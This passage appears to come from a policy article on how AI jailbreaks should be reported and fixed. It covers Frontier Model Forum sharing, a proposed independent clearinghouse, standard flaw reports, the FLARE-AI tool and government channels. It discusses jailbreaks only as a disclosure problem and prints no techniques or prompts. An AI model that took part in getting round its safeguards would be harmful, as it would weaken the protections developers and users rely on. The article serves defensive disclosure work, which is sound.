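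Developers could also warn each other directly through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, if they are members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely to share jailbreak data and defences. They also ask for public information on how much members use it. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether a report to one company has ever led another to fix the same flaw. SpaceXAI was not on the Forum's June membership list, so other developers might have to warn it about a Grok jailbreak some other way.

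Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed independent body to eventually act as a clearinghouse for the whole industry. Besides having answers assessed and publishing repair times, it would check the researcher's identity and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund supported by the developers.

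Independent grading by the clearinghouse would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though the developers' funding might bring some of it back. Identity checks could discourage people who work under pseudonyms, as many well-known jailbreakers do. The clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks that thieves might target. That risk is a reason to limit who can see the full prompts, but each developer already faces it with the jailbreaks it holds.

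In 2025, Longpre and colleagues called for standard reports of AI flaws, developers' disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. A standard report that recorded the model version, the settings and the number of failed attempts could make it easier for Google to reproduce jailbreaks.

FLARE-AI is the closest existing thing to a clearinghouse. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released this open-source tool in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, so it did not require a new organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it in August as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part. The number of reports that lead to confirmed fixes would be a better test of it than the number submitted.

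Governments could also run a clearinghouse. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency assess severity, authorise public disclosure, and meet developers monthly to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with officials for independent testing and to have staff monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock. It also agreed to join a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, created under a June 2026 executive order, but did not say whether outside researchers could submit jailbreaks there.

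CNAS also lists cutting off public access among the possible government responses to a severe jailbreak. Pliny withheld a technique in July because he feared that outcome, and researchers who share his concern might not report to a government channel. An independent body could receive their reports first, but under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan it would also pass them to the government.
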